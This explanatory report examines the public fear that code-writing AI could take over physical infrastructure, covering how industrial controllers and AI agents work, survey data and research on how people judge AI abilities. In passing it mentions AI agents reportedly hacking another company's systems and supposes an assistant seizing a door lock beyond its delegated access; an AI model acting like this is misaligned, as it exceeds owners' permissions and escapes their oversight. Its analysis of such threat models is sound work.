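# The public fear that AI systems able to write code will take control of physical systems

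## What the fear is, and how software moves machinery

Some people fear that an artificial intelligence (AI) system able to write computer code could use that ability to take control of physical equipment such as power grids, water plants, cars and household devices. Their reasoning is roughly that computers operate all of these things and do what code tells them to do. AI systems now write code quickly and often well, so these people worry that one could write code to break into anything that runs on code and take it over, and that by the time anyone noticed, it would be too late to switch the AI off.

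That is how the matter can look to a lay audience, meaning people with no professional training in AI, programming or industrial engineering. The reasoning is easier to test as a series of separate claims:

1. AI systems can write working code.
2. Physical systems run on code.
3. What can write code can break into what runs on code.
4. Whoever has broken in controls the equipment.
5. The AI system would do this without anyone telling it to.
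6. People could not stop it or undo it.

In this report, a physical system means any equipment that acts on the material world, such as a pump, circuit breaker, vehicle, robot or door lock, together with the computers that operate it.

The six steps are a reconstruction from polls, interviews and public statements. No known study has measured the whole line of reasoning, and people who voice the fear tend to state only one or two of the steps. In April 2026 the polling company YouGov had an AI interviewer ask American adults what they would tell the heads of the big AI companies. (The participants opted in, so they do not represent the country.) One woman over 55 said of AI that "it will start writing its own code -- it's doing that even now". In her next sentence she said she did not want Elon Musk and Sam Altman determining what her government does. She starts from code and arrives at a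 loss of control, but the control she fears losing is political. She does not mention machinery, and most of the six steps are missing from her answer.

The claims that writing code leads to break-ins and that break-ins lead to control are also different in kind from the claim that the AI system would act unprompted. The first two are about ability and the last is about behaviour, so a reader can accept the first two and reject the last. That reader would still face a serious danger, that a person could use an AI system to break in, but the person would be responsible.

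The same outcome is possible without a break-in, because people connect AI systems to equipment themselves to save money or labour. Steps 3 and 4 are then unnecessary, and the fear requires only that the system does something its owners did not intend and cannot stop or reverse. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises owners of essential services who want to put AI into their plants. The agencies say that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need if it failed, which are part of step 6.

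### One pump, from the tank to the office

Engineers use the term operational technology for the computers and networks that read sensors and move industrial equipment, as distinct from the office computers that handle documents and bills. Suppose, for example, that a pump at a water plant lifts treated water into a storage tank, and its operators want to keep the water between 3 and 4 metres deep.

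A sensor in the tank measures the depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller, or PLC, the small industrial computer that switches the pump. The controller runs a short program that an engineer wrote for this job. The program starts the pump if the depth is under 3 metres, stops it if the depth is over 4 metres, and otherwise leaves it as it is, so that ripples don't keep switching it on and off. To start the pump, the program changes a value in the controller's memory, and the controller then sends an electrical signal that closes a switch and lets current through to the motor. The code affects the physical world only through this step. Then the controller reads the sensor again. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the cycle time of such loops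 at anything from milliseconds to minutes. The pump can go through thousands of cycles with no person taking part.

People work one level above the controller. An operator's screen shows the depth of the water and whether the pump is running, and the operator can use it to raise the upper limit from 4 metres to 4.5 or to start the pump by hand. A separate computer, the engineering workstation, holds the software for loading a new program into the controller. Someone who changes a number at the operator's screen is still working within the engineer's rules, but someone who loads a new program can replace those rules.

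A water company with many tanks and pumps will usually monitor them from a control centre. A server there collects readings from each site by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite, and it can send new settings back. It collects the readings at set intervals, and Stouffer and colleagues give 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples. Companies often connect the control centre to their ordinary office network so that managers can see production figures, and they add remote connections so that technicians can diagnose faults without driving to the site.

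Operational technology was originally isolated and ran on specialised hardware with its own communication protocols. According to Stouffer and colleagues, owners later adopted standard computers, operating systems and network protocols to allow remote access and business reporting, and lost much of that isolation. In a company that has connected all these systems, an unbroken chain of computers runs from an employee's email to the pump motor. Each link in the chain may pass only certain kinds of message, and steps 3 and 4 cover how much that protects the pump.

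Step 2, that physical systems run on code, is therefore broadly right, and it holds well beyond waterworks. Operational technology is used in all sixteen sectors the US government classes as critical infrastructure, from dams to hospitals. Office buildings use it too. When an employee holds a badge to a reader, the reader passes the credential to a door controller, a server checks it, and the controller unlocks the door.

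Two kinds of equipment are exceptions. The first kind, such as a valve that a worker turns by hand or an old engine with a mechanical speed regulator, has no digital controls. Digital controls have replaced such devices piecemeal, and industrial components commonly stay in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, so older equipment remains in use beside newer equipment. The second kind has a digital controller but no network connection, so a person has to be next to it to change its code. Designers long built the safety systems that shut down dangerous processes this way, physically separate from everything else, although some recent ones exchange data with the main control system.

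### How a model that produces text comes to run commands

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Program code is also text, so a model trained on enough of it can turn a request in ordinary language into a working program. This is called code generation, and step 1 is only the claim that AI systems can do it.

AI systems can write working code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. Google is reporting on itself here, and it sells the tools in question. The figure also covers only Google, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that the share for the whole industry remains unmeasured. By October Pichai was calling the number "like meaningless" because AI now deeply influences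 every part of the code Google touches. In the same interview, reported in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, he said that engineers were withdrawing faulty code a third less often than before. This is stronger evidence for step 1 than the share of output, which measures only quantity, because the step is about whether the code works, and it supports the step even if Google is exaggerating considerably.

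Code in a chat window does nothing until someone or something runs it. In the first years of chatbots, a person usually ran it by copying it into another program. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can run the code it writes, see the result and continue without a person copying it.

The mechanism is simpler than the word "agent" suggests. Suppose a user asks one to find out why a website has become slow.

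- An ordinary program passes the request to the model, along with a description of the commands available.
- The model produces text, and part of that text is a command, say one that lists the busiest processes on the server.
- The surrounding program recognises the command, runs it on the computer and adds the output to the text that the model receives next.
- The model produces another command in the light of that output, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

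The model itself still only turns text into text, but the program around it has changed. A person installed that program, and it runs with whatever permissions that person gave it. An agent can delete files if its account can. If the account can reach only one folder, the agent starts with access to only that folder, whatever code the model can write. Programmers no longer treat such agents as unusual. In the same April statement, Pichai described Google's engineers as directing whole groups of autonomous agents.

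### Access, control, and who gave permission

Writing code, running it, having access to a machine and controlling that machine are four different things. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that sends the pump a "start" command in Modbus, a standard protocol for industrial networks. Until someone runs it, the program is only text. If the user runs it on a laptop at home, it executes but has no connection to a pump.

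Access means being able to run commands on a computer. To affect the pump, the program has to run on a computer with a path to the pump's controller, and most of a water company's computers don't obviously have one. An intruder with access to the billing department's computers can read bills but can't start motors with that access alone, though it may be a first step toward reaching the plant.

Controlling equipment is harder still, because the intruder must be able to make it do a chosen thing for as long as they choose. Someone who can switch a pump on for only a minute before an operator switches it off has interfered with the pump without controlling it. An intruder who has reached the right network must still work out which controller drives which pump, and which value in its memory means "start". Loading a new program remotely may be impossible, because many controllers have a physical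 key switch, and Stouffer and colleagues advise plants to leave it in the "run" position except while an engineer is programming. Operators watching a screen will also see if a tank begins to overflow, and they can often switch to manual operation. This protection can fail if the intruder falsifies the readings to disguise unauthorised changes, which Stouffer and colleagues list among possible incidents.

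Step 3 is the claim that the ability to write code brings access, and step 4 is the claim that access brings control. In everyday speech, "hacked" can mean either access or control, which may be one reason the difference is easy to miss.

Seized control is control that a person or system obtains without the owner's permission. In a house, that might be a stranger who gets the password to a family's smart lock and can lock and unlock the front door from another city. In industry, it might be an intruder who gains access to the operator's screen at the waterworks, raises the level at which the pump stops, and keeps the staff from setting it back. Neither example requires AI, but the six-step argument puts an AI system in the intruder's place.

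Delegated control is control that the owner has given to an AI system. A homeowner who lets an AI assistant set the thermostat through the day has delegated control of the boiler. In industry, some modern PLCs run small, pre-trained predictive models for jobs such as balancing loads or keeping a machine in a known safe state, according to CISA and its partner agencies. The agencies say that plants typically use predictive models like these close to the equipment and language models in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Delegated control, the shorter route to the feared outcome, therefore already exists in industry, but much of the AI that has it cannot write code.

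Passwords and firewalls are meant to prevent seized control. They do little about delegated control, because the owner has given the AI system access, and safety depends on the limits the owner set and on whether the system keeps to them. Delegated control can also lead to seized control. If the assistant with permission to run the heating found the lock's password in the family's files and opened the front door, it would have seized control of the door, though its control of the boiler would still be delegated.

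## What surveys show people are afraid of

Pollsters have asked people about AI and hacking, about AI running water and power systems, and about AI escaping human control. No known poll combines these into the six-step argument. Each question measures part of the fear, usually mixed with other worries. Some of the highest percentages come from questions that have little to do with physical systems.

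Most of the recent figures come from American polls of September and October 2026. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into another company's systems, which may have affected people's answers. But general opinion of AI hardly changed between March and September. In March, 55% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac University polled by telephone said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026). By the end of September the figure was 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. That change was no larger than the poll's margin of error of 3 points (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).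 These questions are very broad, so a particular fear could have grown without changing the answers.

### Whether AI will hack computers

In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked American adults how much risk they saw of various effects of the growth of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Fewer saw a high risk of widespread job losses (65%) or of people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), and only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. At least 40% of adults therefore see a high risk of hacking but not of extinction, which suggests that many people accept something like step 3, that AI can break into what runs on code, without expecting the worst outcome.

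The hacking question doesn't specify who carries out the attack or what they target. Someone who expects criminals to use a chatbot to steal card numbers would answer "high risk", and so would someone who expects an AI system to break into a dam by itself. The question is about access, in the sense used earlier, so neither answer shows whether the respondent thinks a break-in would give anyone control of the dam.

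Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, asked adults about AI attacks by foreign governments. Nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). But "attack" could mean anything from false news stories to missiles, and a government that uses AI as a weapon is giving the orders, so step 5 is not involved.

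People can also think something is likely without fearing it most. Chapman University in California regularly asks Americans how much they fear each item on a long list. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reported that in the spring 2026 data, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both above cyberterrorism. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year.

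### Water, electricity and vehicles

Only one known survey asks about AI and utilities in the same question. The Harris Poll ran it in 2021 and 2022 for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. The question was "How concerned are you about each of the following related to AI?", and one of the items was "Determining the actions of core infrastructure (e.g. water, electric, gas)". MITRE (2023) published these results, counting everyone who was very or somewhat concerned:

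| Item | October 2021 (2,037 adults) | November 2022 (2,050 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Core infrastructure | 77% | 63% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 76% | 64% |
| Use for malicious intent | 82% | 78% |

Infrastructure had the largest fall of the five items, and the reason is unclear. The second round ended about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the software business had watched an AI system write a program. The figures therefore don't measure how people who have watched one write a program feel about their water supply.

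Even at the time, the question was about delegated control. An AI system that "determines the actions" of a water network most naturally means one the water company has put in charge. Someone who trusted the company's AI but feared an intruder's would have had to choose the item about malicious use, which doesn't mention water.

In February 2024, MITRE and Harris ran another survey on infrastructure, this time about threats to it. Snow (2024), writing for the American water industry's security information centre, reports that the survey covered 2,046 adults and that 57% put water and wastewater among the three kinds of infrastructure whose loss to an attack would most affect daily life. Help Net Security's *Public anxiety mounts over critical infrastructure resilience to cyber attacks* (2024) reports that 78% were concerned about cyberattacks on infrastructure and 51% were not confident that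 the country could recover from one. Those figures cover attacks by anyone, with or without AI. The surveys for MITRE asked about AI running a utility and about attacks on utilities, but 15 months apart and with different respondents. No later poll is known to have combined AI and utilities in one question, though one may exist. No poll is known to have asked whether AI could take over household devices such as locks and boilers.

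Answers to other questions about physical equipment show that people are reluctant to let machines make decisions. In 2022, only 35% of MITRE's respondents were comfortable with driverless ride-hailing cars. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, Birnbaum reported, 36% supported the military's use of AI to select targets and a slight majority opposed it. People may object to delegation for many reasons besides a fear that the machine will act against its owner. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press in an interview published by Boston 25 News that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night. His main concern was that they would take his job.

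### AI acting alone, or people using it

When Quinnipiac asked people in a September poll which concerned them more, 52% said AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm.

The 33% are the Americans who fear AI acting by itself more than they fear its human users, not everyone who fears AI acting by itself. CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about the two dangers separately on 16–18 September. A majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

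People ranked the two dangers the same way before the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commissioned an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms and rated their worry about those that concerned them personally. Of the respondents, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation (Anthropic, 2026). Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than AI "going rogue" did.

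The published figures imply that between a quarter and a half of respondents were worried about AI going rogue, including those who were only "somewhat" worried. At least a quarter were worried about each harm on the list, and a majority was "not worried" about rogue AI and every other harm outside the top three. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI, but the CBS and Quinnipiac polls, which asked different questions, also found more worry about human misuse.

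Most people, then, worry more about the human user, and that worry doesn't depend on step 5, the claim that an AI system would act without anyone telling it to.

### What "control" means in a question

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many gave the same importance to protecting workers. The answers on human control are not strong evidence that people believe step 6, the claim that people could not stop an AI system or undo what it had done, because respondents could want the government to ensure control without expecting it to be lost.

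In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Respondents may have been thinking of unemployment or fake videos rather than AI taking control of physical systems.

Yahoo and YouGov had asked 1,770 adults about this more directly in October 2025. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore". But 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both statements likely. Some of them may have held both views consistently, since a machine could escape human control without being more intelligent than people. Others may have been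 inclined to agree with any plausible statement, in which case the 63% is too high.

People also use "control" in other senses when they explain their concerns. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2025. They asked those who rated the risks of AI as high for their main reason, and classed 17% of the answers as concern over people's ability to control AI. The example they print, from a man in his sixties, is about slow lawmaking: "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". In the same survey, 61% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which is a wish for personal choice, perhaps for a way to switch a feature off.

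*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M. of the research website Clearer Thinking, treats several of these meanings as separate concerns. In October 2025, 403 Americans read short explanations of 16 concerns and rated each one from 0 to 4. Regimes using AI to watch and suppress people ranked third. The concentration of power in a few companies, governments or individuals ranked fifth, people gradually handing decisions over to AI ranked seventh, and superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses human abilities, ranked thirteenth. Most of the gaps between concerns are too small to trust in a sample of that size. But the top three scored clearly higher than nearly everything below them, so this group feared being controlled through AI more than they feared AI getting out of control.

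A poll result about "control" can combine people who fear machines with people who fear governments or technology companies. One woman told YouGov's interviewer that AI was already writing its own code. She belongs to the second group, and YouGov printed her remark under the theme "Governance, regulation and power".

### What people mention without a prompt

When pollsters name a danger, they learn how many people agree that it is one. It is harder to learn whether people think about that danger unprompted, and YouGov's interviews of 15 to 30 April 2026 are one of the few attempts. An AI interviewer held 1,184 conversations with members of YouGov's consumer panel. After the opening request, it adapted its questions, up to 12 in all, to each person's earlier answers. YouGov then used AI to help sort the conversations into 13 themes.

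Everyday usefulness came up in 63% of the interviews and long-term existential risk in 20%. YouGov counted 1,383 mentions of existential risk, nearly six for each person who raised it. The theme covers AI escaping human control, AI as a weapon, shifts of power and large-scale harm in general. To illustrate it, YouGov quoted a man over 55 who said only that AI may change society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined. The 20% figure comes from an opt-in sample.

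The Pew survey does use a representative sample, and its figure is lower. Of the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks as high, 17% wrote about controlling AI, or about 10% of all adults. In the same group, 27% wrote about the weakening of human skills and relationships, 18% about accurate information, and 11% about crime and other misuse.

These numbers are far below the 63% who agreed, when asked directly by Yahoo and YouGov, that AI would probably become uncontrollable. Part of the gap comes from how the questions were asked. Pew asked for a main reason, so a person with three fears usually wrote down one, and YouGov's opening request invites advice to executives more than descriptions of fears. The volunteered figures probably understate how many people have the fear, while the prompted ones include people who hadn't thought about it before being asked.

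None of YouGov's 13 themes of volunteered concerns is about AI taking over equipment. Of the 16 concerns that Travis M. compiled, partly by searching the internet for worries people had expressed, only autonomous weapons centres on dangerous physical machines. Fears about the power grid may have been included in broader categories such as existential risk or misuse. It may also be that few people raise the subject unprompted.

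Among prompted questions, too, the result depends heavily on what counts as a yes. The news organisation Politico and the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults in September 2026 to grade the risk that AI would destroy humanity, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the grades. Set beside the other American polls on extinction, they produce this range:

| Source | When | Answer counted | Share |
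|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Android Central, on Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Blaze, on Politico/Public First | September 2026 | Significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC News | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
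| The Blaze, on Politico/Public First | September 2026 | Almost certain | 17% |

The samples and dates differ, so wording doesn't explain the whole range. But two of the rows come from the same respondents, and the share more than doubles when it includes answers of "significant risk" as well as near-certainty. No comparable set of questions exists for hacking, and the 73% in the ABC poll might change just as much with a different scale.

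### Outside the United States

On 3–6 November 2026, the polling company Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in Russia online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called them definitely justified and 41% more justified than not. These add up to 59%, although the newspaper reports "over 60%". Another 31% called the fears exaggerated. Respondents could call the fears justified without being afraid themselves.

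Older Russians were more likely to call the fears justified, at 68% of those over 60 against 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll of Americans, by contrast, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, though that question was about the speed of AI development.

As in the United States, fewer Russians name AI as a fear when they aren't prompted. In a 2025 survey that apparently let people answer in their own words, 27% named it as a scientific development they feared, up from 15% a year earlier, and 49% said that no scientific discovery worried them. The 27%, reported in RB.RU's *Треть россиян боится развития ИИ, половина не боится ничего*, includes both people who spoke of robots enslaving humanity and people who spoke of losing their jobs.

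Gazeta.ru's *Россияне стали меньше бояться «восстания машин»* (2026) bases its claim that Russians have become less afraid of a "machine uprising" on a count of media articles. Researchers at the Higher School of Economics and the polling company Romir found that the share of articles on this topic fell from about 11% in 2024 to 0.2% in 2026, as coverage shifted to AI-assisted crime, the subject of 44.6% of the articles. The same researchers also surveyed 2,500 people, and 12.7% of them thought of AI as a "superintelligence", down from 21.1% in 2024. That drop is much smaller, and it reflects what people think AI is, which isn't the same as whether they fear it.

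The state-owned Russian pollster VCIOM found that 82% of respondents wanted a person to make the final decision where life and health are at stake, with AI only offering suggestions, as the technology site iXBT reported in *ВЦИОМ* (2026). YouGov reports that people in the United Kingdom felt most strongly and negatively about topics such as creativity and copyright, while Americans were most negative about existential risk.

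### Where the questions stop

No known poll asks the public about step 1, whether the programs that AI writes work. Anthropic's respondents rated AI at 14 workplace tasks, and 75% said it was as good as or better than humans at research, so many would probably accept step 1. Pollsters also seem never to have asked about step 2, so it is unknown how many people believe that code operates their water supply, or that someone could reach it from the internet.

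The ABC question about hacking loosely covers step 3. The most serious omission is step 4, going from breaking in to controlling the equipment, because none of the surveys shows whether people distinguish between an intruder who reads a utility's email and one who opens its valves. Step 5 has the best coverage because of the questions that separate autonomous AI from human misuse.

For step 6, Yahoo/YouGov and Russian Field asked whether AI might become uncontrollable at some unspecified time. No pollster is known to have asked whether engineers could cut a connection or work a pump by hand. The nearest evidence comes from VCIOM, which repeated some of Pew's questions with 1,600 Russians in May. According to Kommersant's *ВЦИОМ*, 78% worried that AI would make people forget how to do things for themselves, compared with 82% of Americans. CISA and its partner agencies have the same worry about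 plant staff, but the people surveyed were thinking of human abilities in general.

Combining the separate results also can't show how many people accept the whole argument. The 73% who see a high risk of hacking and the 63% who expect AI to become uncontrollable come from different samples, polled a year apart. Even if both results came from the same people, the share agreeing with both claims could be anything from 36% to 63%, and each further step in the argument could only lower that share or leave it unchanged.

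## How people judge what an AI system can do from what they have seen it do

Pollsters find out how many people believe a claim, but seldom why they believe it. Someone who has watched a chatbot write a working program has direct evidence for step 1. The same person has probably never seen an AI system break into a computer or run a pump, so their belief in the later steps must have another source. They may be guessing what else such a system can do, remembering a scene from a film, or finding the whole story plausible because its parts fit together. Researchers have tested some of these ways of judging on AI. They established others decades ago with questions about floods, bank tellers and nuclear power, and applying those findings to AI requires a further assumption.

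### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested the guesses people make about how a model will answer one question after seeing it answer another. They call the rule people use to make these guesses the "human generalization function".

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a large language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The size of the revision shows how much the participant generalised from one example. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, without learning the name of any model. The questions came from two standard tests of language models and covered 79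 tasks, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements.

When the researchers paired questions at random, most participants did not generalise and left their estimates unchanged. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. This gave them more revisions to study, but the 18,972 judgements therefore can't show how often people generalise in daily life.

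People who did revise their estimates did so fairly consistently. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that had not, a program trained on the wording of the questions could tell them apart about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some participants explained their reasoning, and one wrote, "This question is just math, it should know."

Mistakes changed people's expectations more often than successes did. In the researchers' model of the data, a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's expectation, and a right answer has a 32% chance. If an AI system answers a simple question about colour correctly, people are unlikely to expect more of it in chemistry, but if it gets the colour wrong, they are more likely to expect less. So judging AI systems this way doesn't always make people more afraid. Someone who has seen a chatbot fail at a simple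 sum could become too confident that no such system could break into a water company.

The important inference in the six-step argument is that a system that can write code can also break into computers. Both tasks involve computers and look difficult, so a lay person might well treat skill at one as evidence of skill at the other. The experiment supports this only by analogy, because its questions had single correct answers that a computer could check, and none required a model to break into anything.

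### Why the rule works better for people than for models

A person who can do calculus has almost certainly learned arithmetic, because schools teach arithmetic first and calculus depends on it. A person's correct answer to a hard question is therefore good evidence that they can answer easier ones. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text without following such an order, and they can succeed at a hard task but fail at one that looks easier.

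Vafa and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also worked out who was playing where after some footballers had swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

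A more capable model can even give worse results to a user who generalises this way. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic. After trying the second, the same user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it single-variable calculus problems, which it gets wrong. The user therefore gets a larger share of wrong answers from the second model, even though it can do everything the first can.

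To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's expectations with the performance of eight of them. They scored each prediction with the formula

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimate of the chance of a correct answer, and α sets how much the model's wrong answers count. If α is 1, right and wrong answers count equally, and GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best average score, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and the much smaller Alpaca came first with 0.392. This suggests that capable models can make people overconfident, but it is not strong evidence, because Alpaca's lead is small and the estimates came from the researchers' statistical model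 of people's expectations, not from people who had seen these particular answers.

A smaller experiment compared models with people directly. Participants saw answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without being told which came from humans and which from AI systems. They were better at predicting whether the humans would get the next question right. When they felt sure of a correct answer, the humans usually gave one, but the participants' confidence was a poorer guide to the AI systems. Because they couldn't tell the two apart, they can't have used a special rule for machines, and the same rule fitted the humans better. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, and both experiments used models that are now well out of date. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, but their skills could still be uneven in ways that surprise people.

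People also judge mainly by what they can see. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios, based on real incidents, in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with the developers, for example in how a company collects its data. The chatbot produced only text and images, so the study doesn't directly address machinery. But someone using a chatbot at home also can't see the obstacles between a program and a pump, such as a separate network or a key switch on the controller. If people overlook what they can't see, they could go from step 3 to step 4 without noticing these obstacles.

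### Tools, brains and the Terminator

How people think of AI may also affect which steps seem natural to them. If they think of it as an assistant or a brain rather than a calculator, they can suppose it has aims of its own, which makes it easier to imagine it acting unprompted, as in step 5.

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. In the largest groups, people compared AI to a brain (10%), a calculator or other tool (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) or a robot (8%).

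None of the 20 groups is about hacking or infrastructure. The group with the closest name, "thief", accounts for 0.5% of the answers and is about AI stealing writing, drawings and jobs. The "lifeform" group, with 2%, covers things that spread and grow, possibly beyond human control, but the printed examples are a plant and a tree of knowledge. One person who compared AI to an animal chose a tame wolf, described as "really cool" but possibly dangerous.

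During the study, the share of answers that described AI as like a person rose by 34%. The comparisons also became warmer, with more mentions of friends and teachers and fewer of computers, but they implied slightly less competence. People can increasingly see AI as a person without becoming more afraid of it. However, the data end before the AI agents described earlier came into wide use, and people may compare agents that act on a computer to other things.

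Cheng and colleagues illustrate the "robot" group with an answer that mentions the Terminator. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he was worried about his job, also cited "Terminator". A film can show people what they haven't experienced, in this case a machine turning on people and people struggling to stop it (steps 5 and 6). It is less help with steps 3 and 4. In *The Terminator*, the military has put the computer in charge of the country's defences, so the machine doesn't need to break in.

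Theusch may have been using a familiar name as shorthand, without expecting events to follow the film. If the film affects how likely people think such events are, a probable reason is what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic in 1973. People judge things to be more common or likely if examples come to mind easily. Most of their participants thought that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The opposite is true, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. This finding is evidence about memory in general and doesn't show that films affect how people judge AI.

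People mention control more often when asked directly about their fears. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans to write down their fears and hopes about AI before seeing anyone else's views. They removed duplicates and grouped the 86 distinct fears into themes. Lost jobs came up 144 times, irresponsible use 66 times, misinformation 55 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times and AI becoming conscious 19 times.

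Hacking and infrastructure are not among the 12 themes in the published table. The theme of irresponsible use includes crime, which could cover hacking, but its examples don't mention break-ins. Moreira and colleagues also left out themes that fewer than ten participants raised, so a few people may have written about power stations. Fear of machines acting alone is easier to find. When participants later chose between 40 statements taken from interviews with prominent people in AI, "Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight" came third.

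For *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups described AI largely by comparing it with humans. Both also thought of it as something that people make and use, which fits a fear of human misuse better than a fear of machines with plans of their own. The published interview questions include an open one about worries but none about hacking or infrastructure. If people think of AI as a kind of human, it would make sense for them to judge its skills as they judge a human's, but the study did not test this.

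### Lay people and experts on the same statements

A comparison with experts can show whether lay people expect too much of AI in general or only of certain things. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years. They put them to 1,110 people in Germany (1,100 in the detailed analysis) and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated a random 15 of the statements on several scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. These are the averages:

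| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risky for me personally | 19 | 35 |
| Useful | 15 | −5 |
| Good overall | −4 | −20 |

Lay people expected less of AI than experts did, but they rated it more likely that "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" and that "AI will destroy humanity". Their higher ratings were concentrated in a few outcomes, including loss of control, so the results don't show that the public overestimates AI's abilities in general.

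Part of that difference may come from how people used the scale. The public's ratings varied less from one statement to the next than the experts' ratings did. If experts rate an outcome as very unlikely and the public stays closer to the middle, the public will appear to expect it more, even if few of them have thought about it much. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, adds that the survey dates mostly from early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT had set off a wave of news coverage.

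The experts are an imperfect standard too. They worked on AI, half of them for five years or less, and nothing in the study suggests they knew much about industrial equipment. Both groups saw criminal use of AI as a serious danger, and this is the closest to hacking of the topics Petrova describes. The statement about losing control of AI doesn't specify how that would happen, so someone could agree with it while thinking of a break-in, delegation or neither.

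### Why a longer story can seem more likely

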